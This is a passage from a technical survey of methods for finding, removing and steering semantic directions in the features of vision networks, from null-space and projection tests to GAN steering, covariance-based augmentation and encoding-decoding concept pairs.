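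The comparison covered five networks, with 10,000 feature vectors from each. DinoViT, which was first trained without labels, had the highest ratio of image score to attribute score, and ResNeXt-101 had the lowest. In DinoViT, removing the null part usually changed the angle to the correct class by less than one degree. The changes in ResNet-50 were larger, especially for porcupines and sports cars. ResNet-50's features therefore contained some information about the class that had no effect on the network's scores.

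Yadid and colleagues also moved the features of sports cars within the null space towards "an image of a jellyfish", setting the step length so that the image score was 40 degrees in every network. The angle to the phrase changed by 5.0 degrees in DinoViT, 9.2 in BiT-ResNet and 11 to 12 in ResNeXt-101, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet. The supplement to *Make it SING* describes attribute scores below about 3 degrees as barely perceptible. It also reports that, for steps of equal length, those in the null space left the classifier's scores almost unchanged, random steps changed them noticeably, and steps along a direction chosen for its effect on the scores changed them a great deal.

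DinoViT's advantage may partly reflect the size of its null space. It has 1,024 features for 1,000 classes, so if the rows of weights are independent, the null space has only 24 dimensions, compared with at least 1,048 of 2,048 in ResNet-50. Removing the null space leaves most of DinoViT's features unchanged. Fixing the image score at 40 degrees makes the steps comparable in size, but a 24-dimensional null space may not contain a direction that leads straight towards a jellyfish.

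The jellyfish test also shares a problem with adversarial images. Each step followed the translator's gradient, so the translated features were bound to move towards "jellyfish". The translator is fairly accurate on ordinary images, with an average cosine of 0.89 between its output and CLIP's own features, but the altered features may not belong to any real image. Yadid and colleagues made pictures of them with a generator that works from CLIP features, and they treat these pictures only as illustrations. Given the generated jellyfish picture, ResNet-50 would compute new features and might well classify it as a jellyfish.

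The null space of the last layer also can't show whether a network uses a direction in conv4_1 or conv5_1. The layers in between can mix and rescale the features, so moving along such a direction may change the final features in ways that affect the scores.

### Removing a direction from a classifier

One can test an earlier layer by changing its features and running the rest of the network. *Line of Sight* (2025), a study of vision-language models, explains that probes often find features with no causal role, so a claim that a model uses a direction needs evidence that the direction affects the output.

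Gupta and colleagues removed directions from vision transformers that relied on misleading cues. In *No Training Wheels* (Gupta, Sethi and Sethi, 2025), one of the examples is a collection of bird photographs called Waterbirds, in which waterbirds rarely appear in front of land. They took only the waterbirds and subtracted the mean features of the underrepresented group from those of the overrepresented group. Because both groups show waterbirds, the difference should mostly represent the background. They scaled this vector to length 1, giving r, and removed it from the features x:

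x′ = x − (r · x)r

If r is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (2, 1), the dot product is 2, and x′ is (0.8, −0.6). x′ is at right angles to r, so its component along r is zero. The subtraction gives every image this same value along r, unlike adding a fixed vector.

In one version, they computed a vector at each layer, chose the one that worked best on validation images and removed it throughout the network. In the other, every layer and position had its own vector. The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

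| Images used for the vector | Original network | One vector removed | Separate vectors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62% (89%) | 76% (92%) | 78% (93%) |
| Landbirds | 62% (89%) | 77% (94%) | 84% (92%) |
| Blond celebrities | 48% (95%) | 65% (94%) | 62% (93%) |
| Men of different ages | 74% (85%) | 80% (88%) | 51% (74%) |
| Women of different ages | 74% (85%) | 77% (86%) | 47% (79%) |

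Removing these vectors raised the bird classifier's accuracy on its worst group by 13 to 21 percentage points, so the classifier had been using something along them. An existing method that retrains the network to do well on its worst group reached 91% on the birds, so the classifier probably still relied partly on backgrounds after the removal.

Gupta and colleagues report no comparison with random vectors. Removing one random direction from many usually changes little, so gains this large are unlikely to be due to chance, but a control would have shown how much of the effect was specific to the background. The last two rows show why specificity matters. There, the task was to classify gender, with age as the misleading cue. Removing separate vectors lowered both worst-group and average accuracy, presumably because the age vectors also contained information about gender.

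*SwordBench* (2026) separately measures how well a vector detects a concept and whether removing the vector leaves performance intact on images without the concept. It tests only final-layer features because later layers can sometimes compensate for a change to an earlier one. So if removing a direction from a middle layer has no effect, the network may still have used that direction before the change.

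### Steering a network that has no classes

Some networks have no class scores to measure. Animal re-identification networks turn each photograph into a vector, called an embedding, and identify an animal by finding the most similar embeddings in a gallery of known animals. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether such a network uses a direction for sex, using 45,232 photographs of 132 gorillas. Nolting and colleagues had adapted DINOv3, a later version of DINO, by training it to place photographs of the same gorilla closer together than photographs of different ones. This training included no labels for sex or age.

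Linear probes could predict sex and age for gorillas that were in neither the network's nor the probes' training data. Given random photographs of one male and one female, the best sex probe scored the male higher 91% of the time. The equivalent figure for age, comparing adults with younger gorillas, was 89%.

To test whether the network uses a gorilla's sex, Nolting and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the features in a middle layer, ran the remaining layers and looked at the five nearest photographs in the gallery. They excluded photographs of the same gorilla, so the nearest photographs showed the other gorillas that the network represented as most similar. At a strength of 16, 24% of the queries switched from a gorilla of the same sex to one of the opposite sex, compared with fewer than 4% when they added random directions instead.

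A large enough push in any direction can also produce nonsense. Nolting and colleagues therefore measured the distance from each gallery embedding to its nearest neighbour and took the 99th percentile as a limit. At a strength of 16, fewer than 1% of the steered embeddings were farther from the gallery than this limit. At 64, nearly all were, so the larger effects at that strength mean little.

The probes could read age almost as well as sex, but the steering results differed. Steering along the age direction had a substantial effect only once many embeddings had left the normal range. Nolting and colleagues found that gorillas of the same age group form tighter clusters, which makes it harder to move a photograph's embedding from one group to the other without crossing a region that contains no embeddings. The test therefore gives little evidence that the network uses the age direction,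 but it doesn't rule this out.

They steered along the probe's weights because the difference of means detected sex less accurately, at 77%. That is a reason to prefer the weights for detection, but the vector that best detects a property is generally not the change that the property makes, as the shadow example showed. Steering along both vectors and comparing the results would have been more informative.

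The 24% also doesn't show that the network needs information about sex to recognise a particular gorilla. Nolting and colleagues left other photographs of the same animal out of the gallery. Those photographs cluster so tightly that steering could hardly have changed the answer if they had been included. The direction may also represent more than sex. In photographs of nursing females, the infant was often among the parts of the image that contributed most to the probe's decision. A vector that partly represents "with an infant" could also move a male's photograph towards the females.

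## Which methods avoid aligned data, and what do they need instead?

When well-matched photographs are scarce, researchers can render or edit counterfactual pairs. Other methods find the direction differently. Each drops at least one form of alignment but needs something else instead, such as a trained network, a program that can make the edit, or labels for object classes.

### A small network that predicts the shift

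Deep Feature Interpolation needs aligned and matched examples for every photograph it edits. Facelet-Bank, the method of Chen and colleagues, needs them only during training. For each training face x, a program computes a shift Δ(x) in the same way as Deep Feature Interpolation, from 200 similar faces in the source and target sets, all warped onto a standard frontal face. A small convolutional network V then learns to predict this shift from the features of x alone, by minimising

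Σ ‖V(φ(x_i)) − Δ(x_i)‖²

The network V works on the same three VGG layers as the early methods and applies three rounds of 3 by 3 filters. A second trained network, the decoder, turns the shifted features into an image, replacing the slow search used in feature inversion. Adding an attribute requires training a new V, but the rest of the system stays the same.

Once V has learned an attribute, it can compute the shift without the example faces. This took 0.0194 seconds instead of 1.09 minutes. The photograph doesn't have to be aligned, because V uses the same filters at every position.

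Suppose the toy network from earlier has a channel for mouths as well as one for moustaches. In the training faces, mouths and moustaches are both at position 5. An attribute vector would record "add a moustache at position 5". A filter has no separate weights for position 5, so it can only learn something like "add a moustache wherever there is a mouth". Given a face with its mouth at position 12, it adds the moustache at position 12. In general, if T moves a feature map F by a whole number of positions, then away from the edges

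V(TF) = T V(F)

The edit therefore moves with the face. The rule covers shifts but not rotations, because a tilted mouth produces different features from a level one. Chen and colleagues show edits that also adapt to a face's pose. This adaptation probably depends on V having been trained on similar poses.

V can improve on its training targets. When Chen and colleagues mapped the size of the shift for adding a beard, the targets had high values in many parts of the picture, while V's predictions were high only around the mouth. Some edits made directly from the targets also changed the skin colour. With a squared error, the best prediction is the average target over all training faces that look alike in the relevant region, so V in effect pools information from far more than 200 examples. If one face's neighbours happen to have striped collars and another's don't, V can't predict the stripes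 from the face, and they average out.

A consistent mismatch in age would not average out in this way, so V could learn to add wrinkles to any forehead. Facelet-Bank therefore doesn't need the photograph being edited to be spatially aligned, but training still requires spatial alignment and matched sets. It also assumes that the features around each position are enough to determine the change there. The area they cover can be large, since each prediction in the deepest of the three layers depends on a patch about 250 pixels wide.

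### Unpaired but still aligned

Many generative models learn from "unpaired" sets, which means only that no image has a counterfactual partner. *GeneGAN* (Zhou, Xiao and colleagues, 2017) trained such a model on one set of faces with eyeglasses and another without. It still required the glasses to be in about the same place in every picture, and used facial landmarks to align the faces.

GeneGAN's encoder splits each image into a background code and an object code. During training, the decoder rebuilds both original images and makes two new ones by exchanging their object codes. If one image shows a man with glasses and the other a man without, the new images should show the first man without glasses and the second wearing the first man's pair. A discriminator network assesses whether each new image looks like a member of the appropriate set, with or without glasses.

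When Zhou and colleagues' method moved sunglasses from one face to another, the sunglasses sometimes turned into ordinary glasses. To discourage this, they added an optional rule that the sum of the two original images should nearly match the sum of the two new ones at every pixel. Dark lenses removed from one face should then reappear at the same pixels on the other. This works only if the eyes are at the same pixels in both pictures.

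In return, GeneGAN gives the user more control over the object's appearance. It can copy the glasses in a particular photograph, whereas a single attribute vector for glasses adds an average pair. But its discriminator compares whole sets of images, so it could also make the generator reproduce unwanted differences between the sets.

### Learning from a programmed edit

For simple changes, a program can make an exact counterfactual pair, as White did with a blur filter. *On the "Steerability" of Generative Adversarial Networks* (Jahanian, Chai and Isola, 2019) used this idea to find directions for camera movements and colour changes. These directions are in a generator G, which turns a random vector z into a picture, rather than in a classifier.

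To find a direction for zooming, they generate a picture G(z) and have a program enlarge its centre. They then generate a second picture from z + αw and adjust w to make it resemble the enlarged one. Repeating this for 20,000 random vectors and various amounts of zoom gives one direction for all of them:

w = argmin E[ L(G(z + αw), edit(G(z), α)) ]

Here L measures the difference between the two pictures, usually pixel by pixel, and E is the average over random pictures and edit strengths. The method needs no labelled attributes or source and target sets. The pictures don't have to be spatially aligned with each other, because the method compares each one only with its own edited copy.

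Jahanian and colleagues programmed horizontal and vertical shifts, zooms, rotations and changes in colour. Some edits leave part of the frame empty, and the comparison ignores that part, so the generator has to fill it in. When they moved a daisy down, sky appeared above it, and when they moved it up, grass appeared below.

Unlike a flattened feature map, the generator's z has no grid of positions, and later layers determine where everything appears in the image. One vector can therefore move many different objects.

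The edits have limits, however. A Persian cat stopped growing beyond a certain zoom, and no setting rotated a pizza. The colour direction turned red sports cars blue but left fire engines red. Jahanian and colleagues suspected that the generator could produce only the kinds of variation in its training photographs, and tested this on 100 ImageNet classes. For each class, they measured how much a property varied in the photographs and how far the direction could change it. The correlation was 0.59 for brightness and between 0.28 and 0.39 for zooms and shifts. Variety in the training data evidently matters, but the correlations leave most of the difference between classes unexplained.

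Experiments that changed the training data gave more direct evidence. A small generator trained on handwritten digits allowed larger edits when its training data included shifted, zoomed or otherwise edited copies of the digits. Training the generator and the direction together allowed still larger edits. Neither approach worked on the small photographs of CIFAR-10.

Even with exact pairs, an edit can also change things it wasn't meant to. In the generator BigGAN, increasing the brightness turned an erupting volcano into a dormant one, although the program that made the target had only brightened the picture. The generator may be unable to produce the target exactly, so the search finds the closest picture it can make, which may differ in other ways. Brightness and the state of the volcano were apparently linked in BigGAN. StyleGAN, another generator, could change colours without altering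 the rest of the picture, and even made green faces.

The method says little about classifiers, since a generator and a classifier may arrange the same property quite differently.

### Sampling directions without naming them

Some uses of semantic directions don't require knowing what each direction means. In *Regularizing Deep Networks with Semantic Data Augmentation*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020) varied the training examples to train better classifiers. They shifted an image's features in ways that should leave its class unchanged, such as giving a car a different colour or background, whereas the usual method is to flip or crop the image.

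Finding these directions by subtracting average features would require two sets of images for every possible change in every class. Choosing directions at random requires no images but makes little sense, because a car's features might move in the direction for eyeglasses. Wang and colleagues therefore used the variation within each class to choose directions. Some people wear glasses and others don't, so the features of people vary in the direction for glasses. They hardly vary in the direction for propellers, although the features of aeroplanes do vary in that direction.

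Their method, Implicit Semantic Data Augmentation, keeps a running estimate of each class's covariance matrix. If h is the feature vector that enters the last layer and y is the image's class, the shifted features follow the distribution

h̃ ~ N(h, λΣ_y)

This is a normal distribution centred on the original features. Σ_y is the covariance matrix for class y, and λ sets the strength of the shifts. Since the early estimates of Σ_y are poor, λ starts near zero and grows during training.

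Under the additive model from the section on matched sets, one can work out what such a shift contains. If a share p_j of the class has attribute j, independently of the other attributes, each draw adds

√(λ p_j(1 − p_j)) g_j v_j

for every attribute at once, where g_j is a random number from a standard normal distribution. Suppose half the men in a class have beards, half are old, and λ is 0.5. A draw with g_beard = 1 and g_old = −1 adds about a third of a beard and takes away about a third of the change from young to old. Nobody has a propeller, so p is 0 and that direction never appears.

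The covariance matrix is not enough to identify the individual attributes. If beards add (3, 0) to the features and old age adds (0, 3), the features vary equally in every direction. Two attributes that added (2.12, 2.12) and (2.12, −2.12) would produce the same matrix. Recovering "beard" would take further information, such as labels.

Wang and colleagues didn't need to draw any samples in practice. They derived an upper limit on the average training loss over infinitely many draws, and minimised that instead. The formula is the usual classification loss, except that the score of each wrong class k becomes

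w_k · h + b_k + (λ/2)(w_k − w_y)ᵀ Σ_y (w_k − w_y)

The extra term is large when the variation within class y strongly affects the choice between y and k. For example, suppose cat features have a variance of 1 in shape and 4 in background. If the weights for "fire engine" and "cat" differ by (1, 0.5) in these coordinates and λ is 0.5, the extra term is 0.25 × (1 × 1² + 4 × 0.5²) = 0.5. If the classifier ignores the background, the difference is (1, 0) and the extra term falls to 0.25. Training therefore discourages the classifier from relying on properties that vary widely within a class.

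In 2020, Wang and colleagues' method lowered ResNet-50's error on ImageNet from 23.0% to 21.9%, close to the 21.7% of the much larger ResNet-101. Across the seven networks tested, error fell by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, and training took 5% to 8% longer. But full covariance matrices didn't fit in memory for ImageNet, so Wang and colleagues kept only the variance of each coordinate. The ImageNet results therefore can't show that directions combining several coordinates are useful.

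A comparison on smaller images provides better evidence for that. The table shows one network's classification errors with different covariance matrices.

| Shifts in feature space | Error on CIFAR-10 | Error on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.82% | 18.58% |
| Equally large in every direction | 3.63% | 18.53% |
| Each coordinate's variance within the class | 3.70% | 18.23% |
| One full covariance matrix for all classes | 3.67% | 18.29% |
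| A full covariance matrix for each class | 3.58% | 17.98% |

On CIFAR-100, shifts with no preferred direction hardly helped, while shifts based on the covariance within each class lowered the error by 0.6 points. On CIFAR-10, the differences between the four kinds of shift were no larger than the variation between training runs.

The method needs none of the three forms of alignment. It uses features from which average pooling has removed most information about position, and it doesn't require attribute sets or pairs. It does need class labels, and it assumes that typical variation within a class leaves the class unchanged. The user can set the overall strength of the shifts but can't choose a particular change.

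### Finding pairs of directions in unlabelled images

In *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) look for two directions per concept and name them afterwards. The decoding direction w detects the concept, like the weights of a probe. The encoding direction s is the change in the features when the concept becomes stronger, like the pattern of Pahde and colleagues. In the earlier example with shadows, the decoding direction for a beard was (1, −0.8) and the encoding direction was (1, 0).

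They use a classifier's last convolutional layer and treat the list of channel values at each position as a separate example. A wheel on the left of one picture and a wheel on the right of another are then two points in the same space, so the images don't have to be spatially aligned. They assume that the features x at each position are a sum:

x = α_1 s_1 + α_2 s_2 + … + distractors + c

Each α is the strength of one concept, the distractors are variation unrelated to any concept, and c is a constant.

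The method starts with a chosen number of detectors, often as many as the layer has channels. Each computes w_i · x − b_i and converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts all the detectors so that only a few respond at any position, since a small image patch usually shows only a few things. Further penalties prevent a detector from responding almost everywhere or almost nowhere.

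The encoding directions come from the same regression formula as the pattern, with the detector's output in place of a label. Doumanoglou and colleagues apply the formula only to positions where the detector responds. Suppose every position shows either a car or a tree. Across all positions, more car always means less tree, so the formula would give s_car − s_tree, which is 45 degrees from s_car if the two vectors are equally long and at right angles. Among positions that show cars, the strength of "car" still varies. Doumanoglou and colleagues assume that it no longer varies together with "tree", in which case the formula gives s_car.

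Another condition makes each decoding direction perpendicular to the encoding directions of all other concepts, so that adding a tree doesn't trigger the car detector. With this condition, the method recovered every encoding direction almost perfectly in a test on artificial data with three known concepts. Without it, the directions were less accurate, and the typical error in the measured strengths rose from 0.06 to 0.31. The artificial data followed the assumed sum exactly, so the test shows that the method can work when features have this form, but not that real features do.

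The final part of the method connects the directions to the classifier's decisions. During training, the method shifts the features at every position to a point where each detector's output is midway between "present" and "absent". It favours directions for which this shift also makes the classifier's prediction uncertain. If the classifier could still recognise a kitchen after the shift, the concepts would be missing something that it uses. In the stricter version, the shift may use only the encoding directions.

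In some networks, many more encoding directions had a statistically significant effect on at least one class when Doumanoglou and colleagues used the stricter version together with the perpendicularity condition. The number rose from 93 to 673 in EfficientNet, which had 1,120 pairs of directions, but only from 291 to 304 in ResNet18, which had 448 pairs.

### Where the names come from

The directions have no names at this stage. Doumanoglou and colleagues name them with an existing procedure called Network Dissection, which uses Broden, a collection of about 63,000 pictures in which people have marked 1,197 concepts. The procedure compares the regions where each detector responds with the regions marked for each concept. The score is the total area in both regions across the collection, divided by the total area in either. Each detector gets the name of its highest-scoring concept.

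A detector needs an overlap score of only 0.04 to count as interpretable, which two regions of equal size reach if they share 8% of their area. In a ResNet18 trained to recognise scenes, 407 of 512 detectors met this threshold, with 269 different names among them. When a detector responded, its name was right 81% of the time on average, but it found only 20% of the places showing that concept. Detectors trained on the marked regions were right 84% of the time and found 60% of the places. Several unsupervised detectors often share a name but respond to different examples of the concept, so "grass" may have two directions.

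The results were weaker for VGG16, where 367 of the 512 learned detectors received a name but only 85 of the names were different. Using the network's 512 individual channels as detectors gave 90 different names without any further training, though the learned detectors responded to more uniform sets of images than the channels did.

Human labels are therefore still needed to name the directions, though not to find them. A concept that nobody has labelled can't get its own name, even if the network has a clean direction for it.

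### Turning a driveway into a runway

To change a concept at a position, Doumanoglou and colleagues move the features along the encoding direction until the detector gives a chosen value t:

x′ = x + [(t − w · x) / (w · s)] s

In the shadow example, setting t = 1 moves a clean-shaven man from (0, 0) to (1, 0), which adds a beard without changing the shadow.

They demonstrated this on a photograph that the ResNet18 classified as a driveway with 69% confidence. For each edit, they removed one concept from the relevant positions and then added another. They took the values of t from the extremes of the range that the detector produced on Broden.

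| Edit | After the removal | After the addition |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the road with a building | Driveway, 30.5% | Outdoor apartment building, 22% |
| Replace the building with an aeroplane | Driveway, 70.4% | Runway, 57% |

The road evidently contributed to the classification as a driveway, while removing the building made almost no difference. An aeroplane next to a road suggests a runway. But this is a single photograph, and the extreme values of t may have produced features that no real picture would have. Doumanoglou and colleagues changed only the features, without converting them into an image, so the example shows how the classifier responds but not what the edited scene would look like.

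One check of the directions used a known cue in a small network trained to recognise chess pieces. Half of the training pictures of rooks had the word "rook" written in a corner as a watermark. One of the method's six directions had a cosine of 0.99 with a pattern computed from labelled examples of the watermark. Weakening the watermark along this direction raised accuracy on watermarked test pictures from 34% to 65%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell by only one point. A random direction had no effect in nine of ten trials. However, the dataset had only 210 pictures, and a printed word in a fixed corner is easier to isolate than a facial feature such as a beard.

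For ordinary concepts, they had no true pairs, so they took pictures containing a concept, altered the pixels to make its detector respond more strongly, and recorded how the features changed. About 90% of the encoding directions had a cosine above 0.7 with this change. That is good agreement, but strengthening a detector's response doesn't necessarily make the object more prominent, as adversarial images show.

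The method does not need spatial alignment, attribute sets or counterfactual pairs, but it depends on concepts having linear directions. Doumanoglou and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks and never looked for more concepts than the layer had channels. They leave to future work a comparison with sparse autoencoders, which researchers usually use to look for many more concepts than channels.

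### Choosing between the methods

The methods that need the least alignment are the least helpful for adding a beard to a photograph. Covariance sampling can't single out beards, and a programmed edit can't produce one. Encoding-decoding pairs would help only if they happened to yield a beard direction and someone could recognise it. Facelet-Bank and GeneGAN can learn the edit, but only from aligned, labelled faces.

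| Method | Data needed | Assumption made | Control obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Feature Interpolation | Spatially aligned, matched sets for each photograph | Similar images need the same shift | A chosen attribute and strength |
| Facelet-Bank | Spatially aligned, matched neighbours during training only | Nearby features determine the change at each position | A chosen attribute and strength, in faces that need not be aligned |
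| GeneGAN | Two unpaired but spatially aligned sets | An image separates into an object and a background | A copy of the object in a chosen picture |
| GAN steering | A trained generator and a program for the edit | The generator can produce the edited pictures | A chosen edit and strength, in generated pictures |
| Implicit Semantic Data Augmentation | Images with class labels | Variation within a class leaves the class unchanged | Overall strength only |
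| Encoding-decoding pairs | Varied unlabelled images, plus marked images for naming | Concepts have linear directions, and few occur at each position | A discovered concept at chosen positions, in features only |
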